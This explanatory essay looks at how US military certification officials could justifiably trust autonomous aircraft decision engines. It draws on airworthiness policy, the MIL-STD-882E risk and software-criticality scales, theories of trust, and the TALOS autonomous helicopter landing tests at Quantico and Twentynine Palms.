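# How military certification officials can justifiably trust the decision engines of autonomous aircraft

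## What do certification officials approve, and what do they leave to the pilot?

Airworthiness is the ability of an aircraft, in a particular configuration, to take off, fly and land safely within approved limits. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges the airworthiness of airliners and private aircraft, while each armed service certifies the aircraft it operates. The FAA has no jurisdiction over military aircraft except in air traffic control. The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which handles the engineering of the Navy's aircraft, explains this division in its *Non-POR UAS Brief* (2023), written for units that fly uncrewed aircraft outside NAVAIR's regular programs.

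### Airworthiness and the flight clearance

Every aircraft that the Navy or Marine Corps flies, crewed or uncrewed, needs a flight clearance. The manual that governs the process defines a clearance as a formal document that provides assurance of airworthiness and safety of flight, and confirms that the right authority has accepted the remaining risk (NAVAIR, 2016). Safety of flight is broader than airworthiness. It covers the survival of the crew, people on the ground, property and the environment, and requires that the potential harm to them stay within accepted limits. Officials can still clear an uncrewed aircraft that is less airworthy than a crewed one, with a higher chance of catastrophic failure, if they restrict where and how it flies.

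The commander of NAVAIR has the authority to grant clearances and delegates its daily use to an airworthiness office, AIR-4.0P, at Patuxent River in Maryland. The officials there depend on specialists called Technical Area Experts. Each expert reviews the evidence in one field, which can range from an informed opinion to a large body of test data, and signs only for that field. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020), a dissertation written by a serving naval officer in close contact with this office, lists the experts who would have to sign before a helicopter could choose its own landing site. Their fields are system safety, software engineering, flying qualities, flight controls, two branches of avionics, and how people interact with the system. The list also includes the "class desk", the engineering lead for that type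 of aircraft, but no one whose job is to evaluate pilots.

The other American services work in much the same way. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024), each military department, including the Army, must have an airworthiness authority who is a general, an admiral or a civilian of equivalent rank. The authority's assessors must be independent of the programs whose aircraft they assess. The Air Force's authority is the commander of Air Force Materiel Command. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025) says the commander designates a Technical Airworthiness Authority to lead the engineers and issue approvals. In Canada, the Department of National Defence's standing order *DAOD 2015-0, Airworthiness* lists the commander of the air force and an Airworthiness Authority as the holders of authority.

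The American authorities share a handbook of engineering criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, describes the December 2014 edition as a collection of criteria, standards and methods of compliance for crewed and uncrewed aircraft with fixed or rotary wings. The criteria define what a design must achieve, the standards define how well it must do so, and the methods of compliance are ways to demonstrate the result. The authority selects the criteria that suit the aircraft's type and intended use.

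A clearance covers one configuration within stated limits. A helicopter needs one from the moment its rotors turn. Changing the configuration or operating outside those limits requires a new or revised clearance. This includes software changes, so officials must conduct another review after a revision to the flight control system, any system that feeds it data, or an uncrewed aircraft's ground station or data link.

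NAVAIR's manual also has a chapter on what a clearance does not do. A clearance does not authorise anyone to operate the aircraft, approve the crew, or guarantee that the aircraft will perform its intended function. Costello describes the clearance more broadly, as a certification that a qualified pilot can safely complete the mission with this aircraft, but the manual's narrower wording is the better guide because the manual is the governing text. The engineers vouch for the aircraft within its limits, and the evidence that it can do its job comes mainly from operational test, described below.

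Clearances may be interim or permanent. An interim clearance lasts until a set date or until a stated condition is met. It covers aircraft that are new, have a non-standard configuration or must fly outside the usual limits. Test programs fly under interim clearances, and fleet squadrons sometimes do too.

A permanent clearance takes the form of the aircraft's operating manual. The Navy calls these manuals NATOPS, short for Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization. They contain the procedures, limitations and training requirements for the type, with a companion volume for weapons and mission systems. Officials leave part of the decision about risk to the operator. In its briefing, NAVAIR explains that the warnings, cautions and notes in a clearance describe the residual risk so that the operator can decide what to do about it.

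### From requirement to clearance

In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu simplify the route to a clearance into six steps. The service works out what the aircraft must be able to do, then awards a contract for it. The contractor checks that the software meets the contract's requirements, then runs it in simulation. These checks come early because faults found later cost more to repair. Developmental test and operational test follow, both in the air. Officials grant several clearances during this process, although the simplified account puts the clearance at the end. Even the first test flight needs an interim clearance, and only the permanent one is granted after testing is finished.

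Developmental test checks whether the aircraft meets its contract. Test pilot school graduates fly it under controlled conditions through a series of test points, most of them objective. One might be whether the aircraft reaches 300 knots in a level acceleration at 10,000 feet. The team also grades the faults it finds. A part 3 deficiency is a nuisance. A part 2 deficiency needs some human action to overcome it, such as pressing extra buttons to make the flight management system work. A part 1 deficiency rules out the mission or may cause a major accident, and programs normally deal with it before the aircraft moves on. Part 2 deficiencies matter for autonomous aircraft because they are tolerable only as long as a human is there to make up for them.

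In operational test, crews with fleet experience fly the aircraft in conditions like those of real missions and judge whether it is suitable. Costello and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that must join several others in striking a distant target in contested airspace. No single measurement can show whether it is suitable for that mission, and the verdict is largely the test team's opinion. An aircraft can meet every requirement in its contract and still fail operational test. According to Costello and colleagues, this is one reason why operational test is the only kind of test that federal law requires.

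A pilot flies the aircraft in both kinds of test, so the results describe the two together.

### How a commanding officer qualifies a pilot

The commanding officer of a lieutenant's squadron judges whether that lieutenant will turn back when the weather worsens, which can't be determined from the engineers' files. Costello calls the Navy's way of making this judgment a trust process, in contrast to the engineering process behind the clearance.

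Some of the requirements for a helicopter aircraft commander, the pilot who takes charge of a Navy helicopter and is responsible for it, are numerical. A candidate needs at least 500 flight hours, including 150 in rotary-wing aircraft, and as many hours in the particular model as the commanding officer requires. By then the candidate has qualified as a second pilot, with examinations on the aircraft's systems, weight and balance, navigation, and search and rescue, and has completed a syllabus of training flights.

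The candidate then faces an oral board. Costello sat in on three, at two squadrons. The squadron's second in command usually presides, and most of the members far outrank the candidate because the Navy wants to see the candidate under stress. The session lasts about two hours. A junior officer asks for facts from memory, such as an oil pressure limit. The heads of department describe situations, often from their own experience, and ask what the candidate would do. One commanding officer likes to pose a problem with no right answer, in which the pilot must decide about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery. The board makes a recommendation, and the commanding officer decides. Flight hours and examinations are not enough if the commanding officer does not yet trust the candidate's judgment.

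Three boards are a small sample, and Costello found that boards vary with the squadron's leadership and mission. But the Navy's written requirements also call for both judgment and proficiency. Jet pilots qualify through a different process, which also depends on the commander's trust. They count as fully qualified once they are allowed to lead a section of two aircraft, usually within two and a half years of joining a fleet squadron.

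This trust mainly concerns off-nominal conditions, meaning failures, surroundings or events that were not planned for. Costello remarks that any pilot can follow directions when everything goes well. A commander cannot rehearse every possible emergency with a candidate, so he or she has to infer from that person's training record, flying and answers to the board how they will behave in a situation nobody has foreseen.

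The engineers can approve an aircraft without having foreseen everything that may happen to it, because a pilot whose judgment a commander has examined will be in charge. The Department of Defense requires the operators of its air systems to be people with a military qualification or, for some civilians, the appropriate FAA certificates. Its 2024 policy makes no provision for software as an operator.

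### Automation, autonomy and the human in the loop

Pilots have handed work to machines since the first autopilot, in 1914. Most of this is automation, in which a system carries out preset actions by fixed rules, such as holding an altitude or flying a published approach. Anyone who knows the input can predict what the system will do.

The Navy's Precision Approach Landing System can land a jet on the moving deck of an aircraft carrier with no input from the pilot. According to Costello, the main requirement for certification is 95% confidence that the average point where the aircraft's hook touches the deck lies within 15 feet of the ideal point, and the Navy repeats the certification on each carrier every 24 months. The pilot must still guard the controls throughout and take over if something seems wrong. Pilots who have not completed a six-month deployment may use the automatic mode only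 in an emergency, because they might fail to recognise an unsafe approach.

Autonomy is authority delegated to a system to choose a course of action from what it senses, without a preset plan for that situation. Costello distinguishes automation from autonomy by its deterministic behaviour, meaning that a known input produces a known response. This distinction is a little loose, since a program can follow fixed rules and still make choices that its designers never worked out. For a certification official, the practical difference is that nobody can list all of an autonomous system's responses beforehand and check them.

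Systems also differ in the role they leave to a human. A human is in the loop when the system waits for their decision before it acts. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can override it, as the pilot does in an automatic carrier landing. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. Usage varies, and Costello uses "in the loop" whenever a pilot or operator carries the responsibility, whether or not they are handling the controls.

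An aircraft is not necessarily autonomous just because the human is out of the loop. The MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed naval helicopter, is an example. As Costello and colleagues describe it, NAVAIR cleared the Fire Scout to fly without a helicopter aircraft commander, but an air vehicle operator remained responsible for its safe operation and programmed parts of the mission before the flight. If the data link failed, the aircraft flew to a preplanned point and landed without evaluating that point, so it would have landed even if someone had parked a truck there. No human could intervene during those minutes, but the aircraft exercised no judgment of its own because people had chosen the landing place in advance.

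The team behind the X-47, an uncrewed jet that landed on a carrier in July 2013, chose the same sort of simplicity to get it cleared. The programmers wrote every emergency procedure into the software beforehand. If the X-47 lost its link, it would fly a planned approach to one of three airfields or ditch in the ocean. At other times, a human could override it.

### The decision engine and the missing judgment

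A decision engine is the software that decides what an autonomous aircraft does, based on the aircraft's picture of its surroundings. Costello describes it as the computer acting as the pilot in command. On a large helicopter, it would handle takeoff, plan the path, avoid obstacles and choose where to land.

If the Fire Scout had carried a decision engine, it could have inspected the landing point after losing its link, rejected it because of the truck and picked a field nearby. In most respects that would be a better aircraft. But no operator would have chosen the field and no engineer would have reviewed it, and officials would have cleared the aircraft under a procedure that leaves such choices to a person the commander trusts.

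A decision engine selected landing sites for a UH-1 helicopter in flight tests in 2017 and 2018, but the FAA required a fully qualified safety pilot to be on board and responsible for the flight. Without such a pilot, nobody is there to work around a part 2 deficiency or read the warnings in the operating manual. When conditions depart from the plan, nobody aboard or on the ground supplies the judgment that the officials assumed when they signed.

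In 2020 the Navy had no approved method for certifying software to replace a pilot. Costello thought the main reason was that no autonomous system was yet mature enough to need one. He asked the commanding officers of two squadrons and their seconds in command, who decide whether a pilot is ready, about the idea of an uncrewed helicopter. They believed a machine could learn simple tasks but doubted it could replace a qualified pilot when things went wrong, and they were glad they weren't being asked to approve it.

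## What does trust mean for an official who must accept the risk?

A commanding officer who qualifies a pilot agrees to depend on decisions that the officer will not be there to correct. Research on trust starts from the same kind of dependence. In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, given that party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

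Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, use a definition of this kind for autonomous machines. Ability carries over easily, because testers can measure how often a decision engine finds a safe landing site. Benevolence is harder to carry over, because software doesn't want the crew to get home as a lieutenant does. The nearest equivalent is whether its designers gave it the right priorities. Integrity becomes a matter of whether the program follows its rules in all conditions. Israelsen and Ahmed concentrate on competence, predictability and whether the situation is normal. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, go further and argue that it is unrealistic to expect an AI to have human qualities such as ethical behaviour. A commander can assume that a pilot would rather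 not hit anyone, but a certification official has to check the design records to see whether the decision engine was built to avoid people.

Most automation researchers use John Lee and Katrina See's account of trust, which defines it as an attitude of expecting an agent to help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Hobbs and Li explain that overtrust can lead people to rely on a system where it is unsuitable, and undertrust can leave a capable system unused. People often assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after it makes a mistake. One pilot in a study of automatic ground collision avoidance thought a single error would make pilots switch the system off.

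Israelsen and Ahmed advise designers to calibrate how people use a system, because self-reported trust can be misleading. They cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised users' reported trust without a corresponding change in their behaviour. For a certification official, the relevant behaviour is the clearance, which may not reflect the official's opinion of the engine. An official who admires an engine may still confine it to a test range. The official's trust is well calibrated if the limits in the clearance match the limits of the evidence.

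### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust is something people have or lack. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, explain the difference to military testers, with particular attention to how people come to trust. An official needs a definition of trustworthiness that somebody can check a system against.

Tate (2021), who works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that advises the Pentagon, gives a three-part definition of a trustworthy system in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*. The system must dependably do its job well when people use it correctly, it must dependably avoid doing undesirable things, and the people it is meant to work with must dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that suddenly needs its driver to act after hours of boredom fails the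 third condition, however well it drives the rest of the time. An uncrewed helicopter has no driver, but it could still fail this condition if planners send it on missions it was never suited to.

Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise it for specified uses. The confidence required depends on the possible risks and benefits. The British government booklet *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes assurance as a structured body of evidence that gives people confidence that they can trust. Under both definitions, a system can be trustworthy even if nobody can yet show that it is. Tate compares this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear.

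Trust is justified when it rests on evidence of trustworthiness and goes no further than that evidence. Suppose an official clears a decision engine for night landings because it performed well by day. Even if every night landing goes well, the official's trust is unjustified because the evidence covered only daytime performance.

### How an official differs from an operator

An operator decides whether to rely on a system during a particular flight, and can change that decision a minute later. Tate distinguishes the operator from a commander or an acquisition executive, who needs assurance before the system goes into use. Interface design, training and familiarity help an operator rely on a system to the right degree, but they do little for an official who must decide before the fleet has any experience with it. The Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation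 in 2023. According to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the Center's work on assuring trustworthiness emphasises the interaction between humans and autonomy. Such work is likely to be less useful to an official when the human is out of the loop.

The official also decides once for every aircraft of the type, so a risk that is small for one aircraft can be much larger for the fleet. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, a "remote" mishap is unlikely but possible in the life of one aircraft, but people can reasonably expect it to happen somewhere in the fleet. A commander who misjudges one lieutenant doesn't make the squadron's other pilots any worse, but if an official misjudges a version of the software, every aircraft that carries it has the same weakness and may fail when it meets the same conditions. A correction can also reach the whole fleet,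 though only after another review.

An operator on the loop can notice a bad approach and stop it, but the official cannot intervene once the aircraft is in the air. The official therefore has to anticipate bad approaches before the flight, or clear only aircraft and places where they would do little harm.

The official does not gather the evidence either. It comes from contractors, test teams and the Technical Area Experts. One kind of trust that Israelsen and Ahmed describe is "institution-based" trust, the belief that existing rules and structures make success likely. Much of an official's trust is of this kind, because depending on the engine requires depending on the contractor to report faults and on the testers to choose difficult trials.

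Israelsen and Ahmed also separate "hard" assurances, which are structured evidence that a system works to its specification, from "soft" ones, which influence how much its users trust it. Certification depends on hard assurances. Tate gives an example of evidence that might persuade the public but should not persuade a regulator. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into its fleet, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight.

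Finally, the official exposes other people to the risk. Pilots usually share the consequences of trusting their own aircraft, but the official will not be on board, and the people who live near a landing site will not have agreed to the risk. This is a reason to hold the official to a more formal procedure, rather than the personal judgment a pilot might rely on.

### How the American services accept risk

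That procedure is in *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, issued in May 2012. GlobalSpec lists the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the active and most current edition. DeLuca and Vega (2024) explain in their briefing *MIL-STD-882E* that the change added the Pentagon's policy on reducing harm to civilians. A working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and the Air Force planned to prepare a new edition, 882F, if the group recommended it and the defence standards council approved.

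The 2012 text defines risk as a combination of how bad a mishap would be and how likely it is. A catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal and negligible mishaps are less serious.

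Probability runs from "frequent", meaning likely to occur often in an aircraft's life, to "improbable", which generally means less than one chance in a million. If a program has suitable data on how often a hazard occurs, it should use them; otherwise it relies on the verbal descriptions. The program then reads the risk level from a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
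|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A program must try to eliminate a hazard before it asks anyone to accept the risk. If the program can't eliminate the hazard, it should change the design to reduce the risk, then add engineered safeguards, then warning devices, and only then rely on signs, procedures and training, which are the weakest measures. Warning devices, signs, procedures and training all work by alerting or instructing people. An aircraft without a crew or operator has hardly anyone to alert or instruct during flight, so its safety depends more on design.

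The level of the remaining risk determines who may accept it, and the standard leaves those assignments to the Pentagon's acquisition policy. Under the version in force when the 2012 text appeared, the program manager could accept low and medium risks, the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, could accept serious risks, and the component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official of the service, could accept high risks. A representative of the users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, but people near the landing site have no such representative.

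The official who issues a flight clearance may not be the person who accepted the risk. Acceptance must come before people are exposed to the hazard, and the program may need to repeat it for a test, for fielding, or after an accident shows that the risk is higher than expected.

### Why software needs a second scale

The matrix works best for parts that wear out or break at a known rate. Software does not fail in this way. According to *MIL-STD-882E*, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The standard therefore adds a second assessment that combines the severity of the possible mishap with how much control the software has over the hardware.

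There are five software control categories. The program combines the category with the hazard's severity to get a software criticality index, where 1 requires the most work. For a catastrophic hazard, the results are as follows.

| Control category | What stands between the software and a mishap | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | No planned means of detecting the error and stepping in safely | 1 |
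| 2. Semi-autonomous | Time for independent safety mechanisms, or for an operator's planned response | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | A separate controller must complete the command, with independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 |
| 4. Influential | The software only informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | The software has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | 5 |

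The index sets the level of rigour, meaning how deeply engineers must analyse and test the software. At index 1, they analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. They may omit the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no safety work. The index sets the minimum work needed to find out what the software contributes to the risk, but it does not measure that risk.

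A program may leave some of this work undone. For index 1 software, it must then record the software's contribution as a high risk. The program manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

### A landing site that nobody checks

For example, an uncrewed helicopter might carry supplies to troops, using a decision engine to choose a landing site and land there without a human check. One hazard is that the engine mistakes an occupied site for an empty one and lands the helicopter on someone. This mishap could be fatal, so its severity is catastrophic.

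The probability is much harder to settle. If the program calls the mishap "occasional", the risk is high and the acquisition executive must decide whether to accept it. If it chooses "remote", the risk is serious and the program executive officer decides. If it chooses "improbable", the risk is medium and the program manager decides. Each step down depends on a judgment about how often software will fail in conditions in which nobody has tried it. The program also has an incentive to choose a lower estimate, because it shortens the route to approval.

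Flight tests alone could not establish the lowest estimate. Suppose the program treats one in a million as the chance of a fatal error on each landing, and wants 95% confidence that the true chance is lower. At one in a million, the probability of n landings without a fatal error is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. This falls to 0.05 after about three million landings, so the program would need that many in a row without a fatal error. It would need even more if one in a million refers to the aircraft's whole life. The landings would also have to resemble those the aircraft will make in service.

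The control category is easier to determine. If nothing can detect the mistake and stop the landing, the engine belongs in category 1, its criticality index is 1, and the engineers must do all the analyses. If the designers add an independent monitor that has time to abort the landing, the engine moves to category 2, but its index for a catastrophic hazard remains 1. The monitor may make the mishap less likely, but the engineers must still do all the analyses of the engine. The index falls to 2 only in category 3, where redundant safeguards cover each hazard and, for example, a person must confirm each site before the helicopter can land.

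Taking the human out is a bigger change than the one task it adds on paper, the analysis of the code, would suggest. If the engine contains a learned component, that component's behaviour comes from training data, and reading the code tells an engineer little about what it will do. Costello and Adams (2023), in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*, warn that techniques designed for deterministic software may not give adequate assurance for functions based on machine learning. A program could therefore complete every task at index 1 and still leave the official with a large gap in assurance.

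Someone also has to answer for the landing. Costello asks who is responsible when an aircraft without a pilot does something unexpected. Costello and Adams adopt the principle in the Pentagon's weapons policy that a human is ultimately responsible for the system and for the decision to delegate authority to it. That responsibility is easy to assign when a pilot is aboard, but without one it is spread among several people, none of whom chose the landing site. The certification official answers for whether the evidence supported the clearance, the acquisition executive or program executive for accepting the risk, and the commander for sending the aircraft on that mission. The standard requires the government to keep the documents supporting each risk acceptance for the life of the system, so investigators can find out who accepted which risk.

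### Civil certification does not allow this choice

A civil authority would have less discretion. Civil software guidance, chiefly DO-178C, assigns each piece of software a development assurance level based on how serious its failure would be. The level determines what the developers must demonstrate. Costello and Adams point out that civil processes do not allow anyone to accept the safety risk of software that misses its required level. The developers must show compliance, or the aircraft may not receive certification.

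The military rule is more flexible, which can be useful when a service needs a capability before the engineers can complete the analysis and can restrict the aircraft to places where few people are at risk. But the flexibility also leaves more to the judgment of the official who signs. If the software does not comply, a civil official can refuse it for that reason, but a military official has to decide, without a formula from the standard, whether the need is great enough to go ahead anyway.

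The civil rule still leaves room for judgment. Someone must decide whether the developers classified the failure correctly. They must also decide whether the requirements describe safe behaviour, because software can meet a poor requirement and still be unsafe.

### Is "trust" the wrong word?

Tate thinks that talk of trust often obscures more than it explains, because it implies that operators, regulators and the public all need the same thing, and that designers can "build in" trust as they might build in accuracy. He would rather ask who needs what evidence, for which claim, and at what level of confidence. On this view, an official has no use for trust and should judge only whether the evidence is good enough, regardless of any feelings about the engine.

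This approach is valuable because a contractor who promises a trusted system has told the official nothing, while a test team can check a claim about how often the engine detects people on a landing site. Tate's questions also make it harder to substitute a persuasive demonstration for evidence.

Evidence never covers every case, though. A helicopter will encounter combinations of slope, dust, wires, wind and people that no tester tried, so an official who clears it has to judge from the tested sites how it will perform at others. Formal risk acceptance does not close this gap, because it applies only to hazards that someone has identified. *MIL-STD-882E* defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority is "willing to accept" without further precautions. The official decides to go ahead although the system could fail, and "trust" is a fair name for that decision.

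Tate's own account allows for trust, since he writes of authorities having enough justified confidence to be "willing to permit" a system's use. What he calls assurance is close to justified trust. The word "trust" does harm when people use it in place of evidence, but not when it describes what an official does after weighing the evidence.

This dependence need not lead the official to approve more than the evidence supports. Landing tests at many dry, open sites can support a clearance to land at other dry, open sites, even though no two sites are identical. The official depends on the testers having noticed the differences that matter. The same tests do not support landing in a forest clearing, and an official who approved that would be guessing.

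### Refusing an aircraft that would have been safer

Officials can err by trusting too much or too little. If they trust too much, they clear an engine with a hidden weakness for the whole fleet. Certification procedures mainly guard against this error, and it is the one that leads to an investigation. If they trust too little, people may die in the crewed aircraft that fly instead, and no one is likely to trace those deaths to a refused clearance. Officials who expect blame only for trusting too much have good reason to be cautious. Costello calls the certification agencies risk averse and thinks they will need a large body of evidence before they accept an aircraft without a qualified pilot.

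The risk matrix does not correct this, because it rates only the new system and not the risk of the alternative. For example, a crewed helicopter might crash once in every 10,000 supply landings, killing all four people aboard. An uncrewed one might crash twice as often, with one crash in ten killing a bystander. Over 10,000 landings, the crewed helicopter would cause an average of four deaths, plus any on the ground, and the uncrewed one 0.2. The uncrewed helicopter would save lives even though it is worse by the usual measure of reliability.

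The figures are invented, and they don't reflect that the crew volunteered for military service and trained for the danger, while the bystanders did not. An official could reasonably give more weight to the bystanders' deaths, although only a very large weight would reverse the result in this example. Restricting the aircraft to uninhabited areas would reduce the conflict between protecting the crew and protecting bystanders.

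This comparison is useful only if someone can estimate how often the decision engine will fail. When nobody can, an official may be right to refuse an aircraft that is in fact safer, because nobody can tell it from a more dangerous one. Tate wrote in 2021 that developers would soon have systems whose use was limited by people's ability to establish their trustworthiness, and no longer by the trustworthiness itself. A service in that position has a reason to pay for better evidence, since its crews carry the risk while the official waits.

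## What happened when a decision engine was judged by the tests a pilot's aircraft must pass?

TALOS, the tactical aerial logistics system, was the decision engine that chose landing sites for a UH-1 helicopter in 2017 and 2018. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Virginia company, developed it for the Office of Naval Research. Costello and colleagues later reviewed the flight records and judged TALOS as if the Navy were deciding whether to clear it. They concluded that it would have passed developmental test but failed operational test.

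TALOS controlled AACUS (the Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System), a package of sensors and software designed to fit any helicopter. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Autonomous Flight System Changes Game*, the idea came from Iraq and Afghanistan, where Marine helicopters carrying supplies often faced improvised bombs and enemy fire. The program lasted five years and cost $98 million. A Marine in the field would request supplies on a tablet, and the helicopter would fly there, find a place to land and wait while the Marine unloaded it.

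Jason Jewell, an Aurora test pilot and one of Costello's co-authors, explains in *Autonomy Experimentation in an Operationally Relevant Scenario* (2019) that the person supervising the aircraft needed no specialised aviation experience. That person could not be expected to make up for the software's poor decisions. During the tests, though, a qualified helicopter aircraft commander sat in the cockpit as safety pilot, watched each decision and could take over.

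### The SWEEP checks

Costello and colleagues studied only the landing, on ground not prepared as an airfield or helipad. Navy and Marine crews assess such ground with a checklist called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power.

| Check | What the crew has to establish | How TALOS handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The site has enough room, clear of obstacles | Scanned the ground with lidar |
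| Slope | The ground is level enough | Made a rough estimate from the scan |
| Wind | The wind is within limits | Compared control inputs with the aircraft's track over the ground |
| Elevation | The site is not too high for the aircraft | Not programmed |
| Escape route | The aircraft can leave safely if the landing goes wrong | Planned a route before each approach |
| Power | The engine has power in reserve | Not programmed |

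The two missing checks made little difference in these tests. Elevation had a negligible effect, and the UH-1 had a power margin of more than 5% at every site. The checks could matter a great deal on a hot day at a high site, when a helicopter has less power to spare.

The lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, built a three-dimensional picture of the ground from about 200 feet up. TALOS then colour-coded the ground: green areas were safe, red areas had an object on them, orange areas were too close to an object, and blue or purple areas were too steep or too rough. Other colours marked places where the lidar had not yet gathered enough data to rule out an object of a certain size. The lidar filled in the picture as the helicopter came closer.

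The contract required a clear circle with a radius of 10 metres, and another 10 metres between its edge and any obstacle. Costello and colleagues elsewhere call the 10 metres a diameter, but they also give a total distance of 20 metres from obstructions, which fits a radius. On that reading, TALOS needed an area 40 metres across with no obstacles, for a helicopter whose rotor is about 15 metres across. The slope limit was similarly cautious. It was 3 degrees, although a UH-1 can land on a slope of 6 degrees.

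TALOS planned the escape route with a rapidly exploring random tree, an algorithm that grows branching paths through open space until one reaches the goal. It kept checking the landing site throughout the descent. If something moved into the landing zone or a check failed, it would break off the approach and fly the escape route to a holding point. At 50 feet it stopped updating its wind estimate, and before touching down it turned the nose into the wind.

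### Six flights at Quantico

For the developmental test, Costello and colleagues used six flights made at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, between 11 December 2017 and 24 January 2018. The flights included the program's final demonstration, which the Office of Naval Research's *Special Delivery* (2017) announced as a success. The test team had choreographed all six to show that TALOS met its contract.

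The team set its own pass mark. TALOS had to make at least 25 autonomous landings, with no approach aborted by the safety pilot for breaking a requirement. It also had to detect an equipment case left on the ground. The team put cases in known positions so that only some landing spots were valid. To test the escape route, they drove a golf cart into the landing zone while the helicopter was descending. TALOS correctly broke off the landing on all five flights that included this test.

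It made 33 autonomous landings with no safety-of-flight issue. One was in a field among rolling hills, and another was at one of the harder sites, a mock forward operating base.

Not every intervention by the safety pilot counted against the pass mark. On the first flight, TALOS picked one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. The safety pilot disengaged it and chose better places. Both spots met every requirement in the contract, so neither case counted as an aborted approach, and without a pilot aboard nothing would have diverted the helicopter.

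This happened because TALOS stopped searching as soon as it found a valid site. Costello and colleagues graded this as a part 2 deficiency, which means a human must work around it. They recommended adding a cost function, a formula that scores each valid site so the software can choose the best one. They gave the same grade to a mismatch between the aircraft's planned and actual performance. On one flight, TALOS planned an escape route that did not match how the helicopter could manoeuvre, so the helicopter strayed outside the route, though it still flew the escape safely.

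TALOS had two part 3 deficiencies, or nuisances. It could not sense shifts in the aircraft's centre of gravity when the cargo changed, which may be why the skids did not touch down together on one flight. Its hovering and landing were also inconsistent in gusty wind, though they stayed within limits.

Costello and colleagues judged that TALOS should go on to operational test despite these deficiencies. That is normal for an aircraft with a pilot, but TALOS was meant to fly without one.

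### Fifteen flights in the desert

The demonstrations impressed senior Marine officers, who asked whether TALOS could resupply real Marines in the field. TALOS flew 15 times at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the California desert, between 29 April and 23 May 2018. The first five flights were preparation, and the other ten supported a large training exercise. Jewell describes the work as part of a logistics experiment. Costello and colleagues treated all 15 flights as an operational test, comparing TALOS's decisions with the safety pilot's opinion.

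Unlike the landing zones at Quantico, those at Twentynine Palms had not been cleared of brush. The desert plants ranged from small shrubs and tumbleweeds to shoulder-high bushes. On the first flight, TALOS assessed four landing zones and found a valid spot in only two. The safety pilot thought that the UH-1 could have landed in a zone that TALOS rejected, although it would have taken judgment and close coordination with the crew.

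The team had also worried about dust. A helicopter landing in a desert can throw up so much dust that the crew can't see the ground, which pilots call a brownout. The lidar might have mistaken the dust for an obstacle and caused TALOS to abandon a good approach. This did not happen, and on 15 May TALOS landed in what the safety pilot considered a full brownout. The software may have had an advantage over a pilot here, since it did not depend on seeing the ground through a window.

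AACUS made its first delivery to Marines in the field on 8 May. Aurora Flight Sciences' *AACUS Makes First Operational Cargo Delivery to US Marines* (2018) lists a 520-pound load that included water, petrol, rations, radio equipment and a cooler that stood in for urgent supplies such as blood.

On 14 May, TALOS was supposed to land on a dirt runway where the helicopter would also refuel. The Marines had laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, as is standard. TALOS treated the sandbags as obstacles, which made the marked spot invalid, and chose a different one. The safety pilot took over and landed where the Marines wanted.

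Near the end of the exercise, Marines needed water and had chosen a landing zone with a lot of foliage. TALOS could not find a spot that satisfied its programming. The safety pilot judged that some of the plants did not matter, disengaged the system and landed by hand.

Costello and colleagues report 46 autonomous landings in this phase, but the rows of their table add up to 47. The table also understates how often the pilot and TALOS disagreed. It records agreement on every point for the first desert flight, even though the safety pilot thought TALOS had rejected a usable landing zone. The columns mostly compare opinions of the sites TALOS selected, so a site it wrongly rejected may be missing from the results.

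### The officers' verdict

Costello and colleagues then shared the results with senior naval officers who qualify pilots as helicopter aircraft commanders. The officers all agreed that TALOS did not meet their threshold for making a qualified pilot's decisions. It could complete the mission only when the situation matched its programming. The officers also expect a pilot to look for the best landing site available, because a better site gives an extra margin of safety, but TALOS chose the first valid one.

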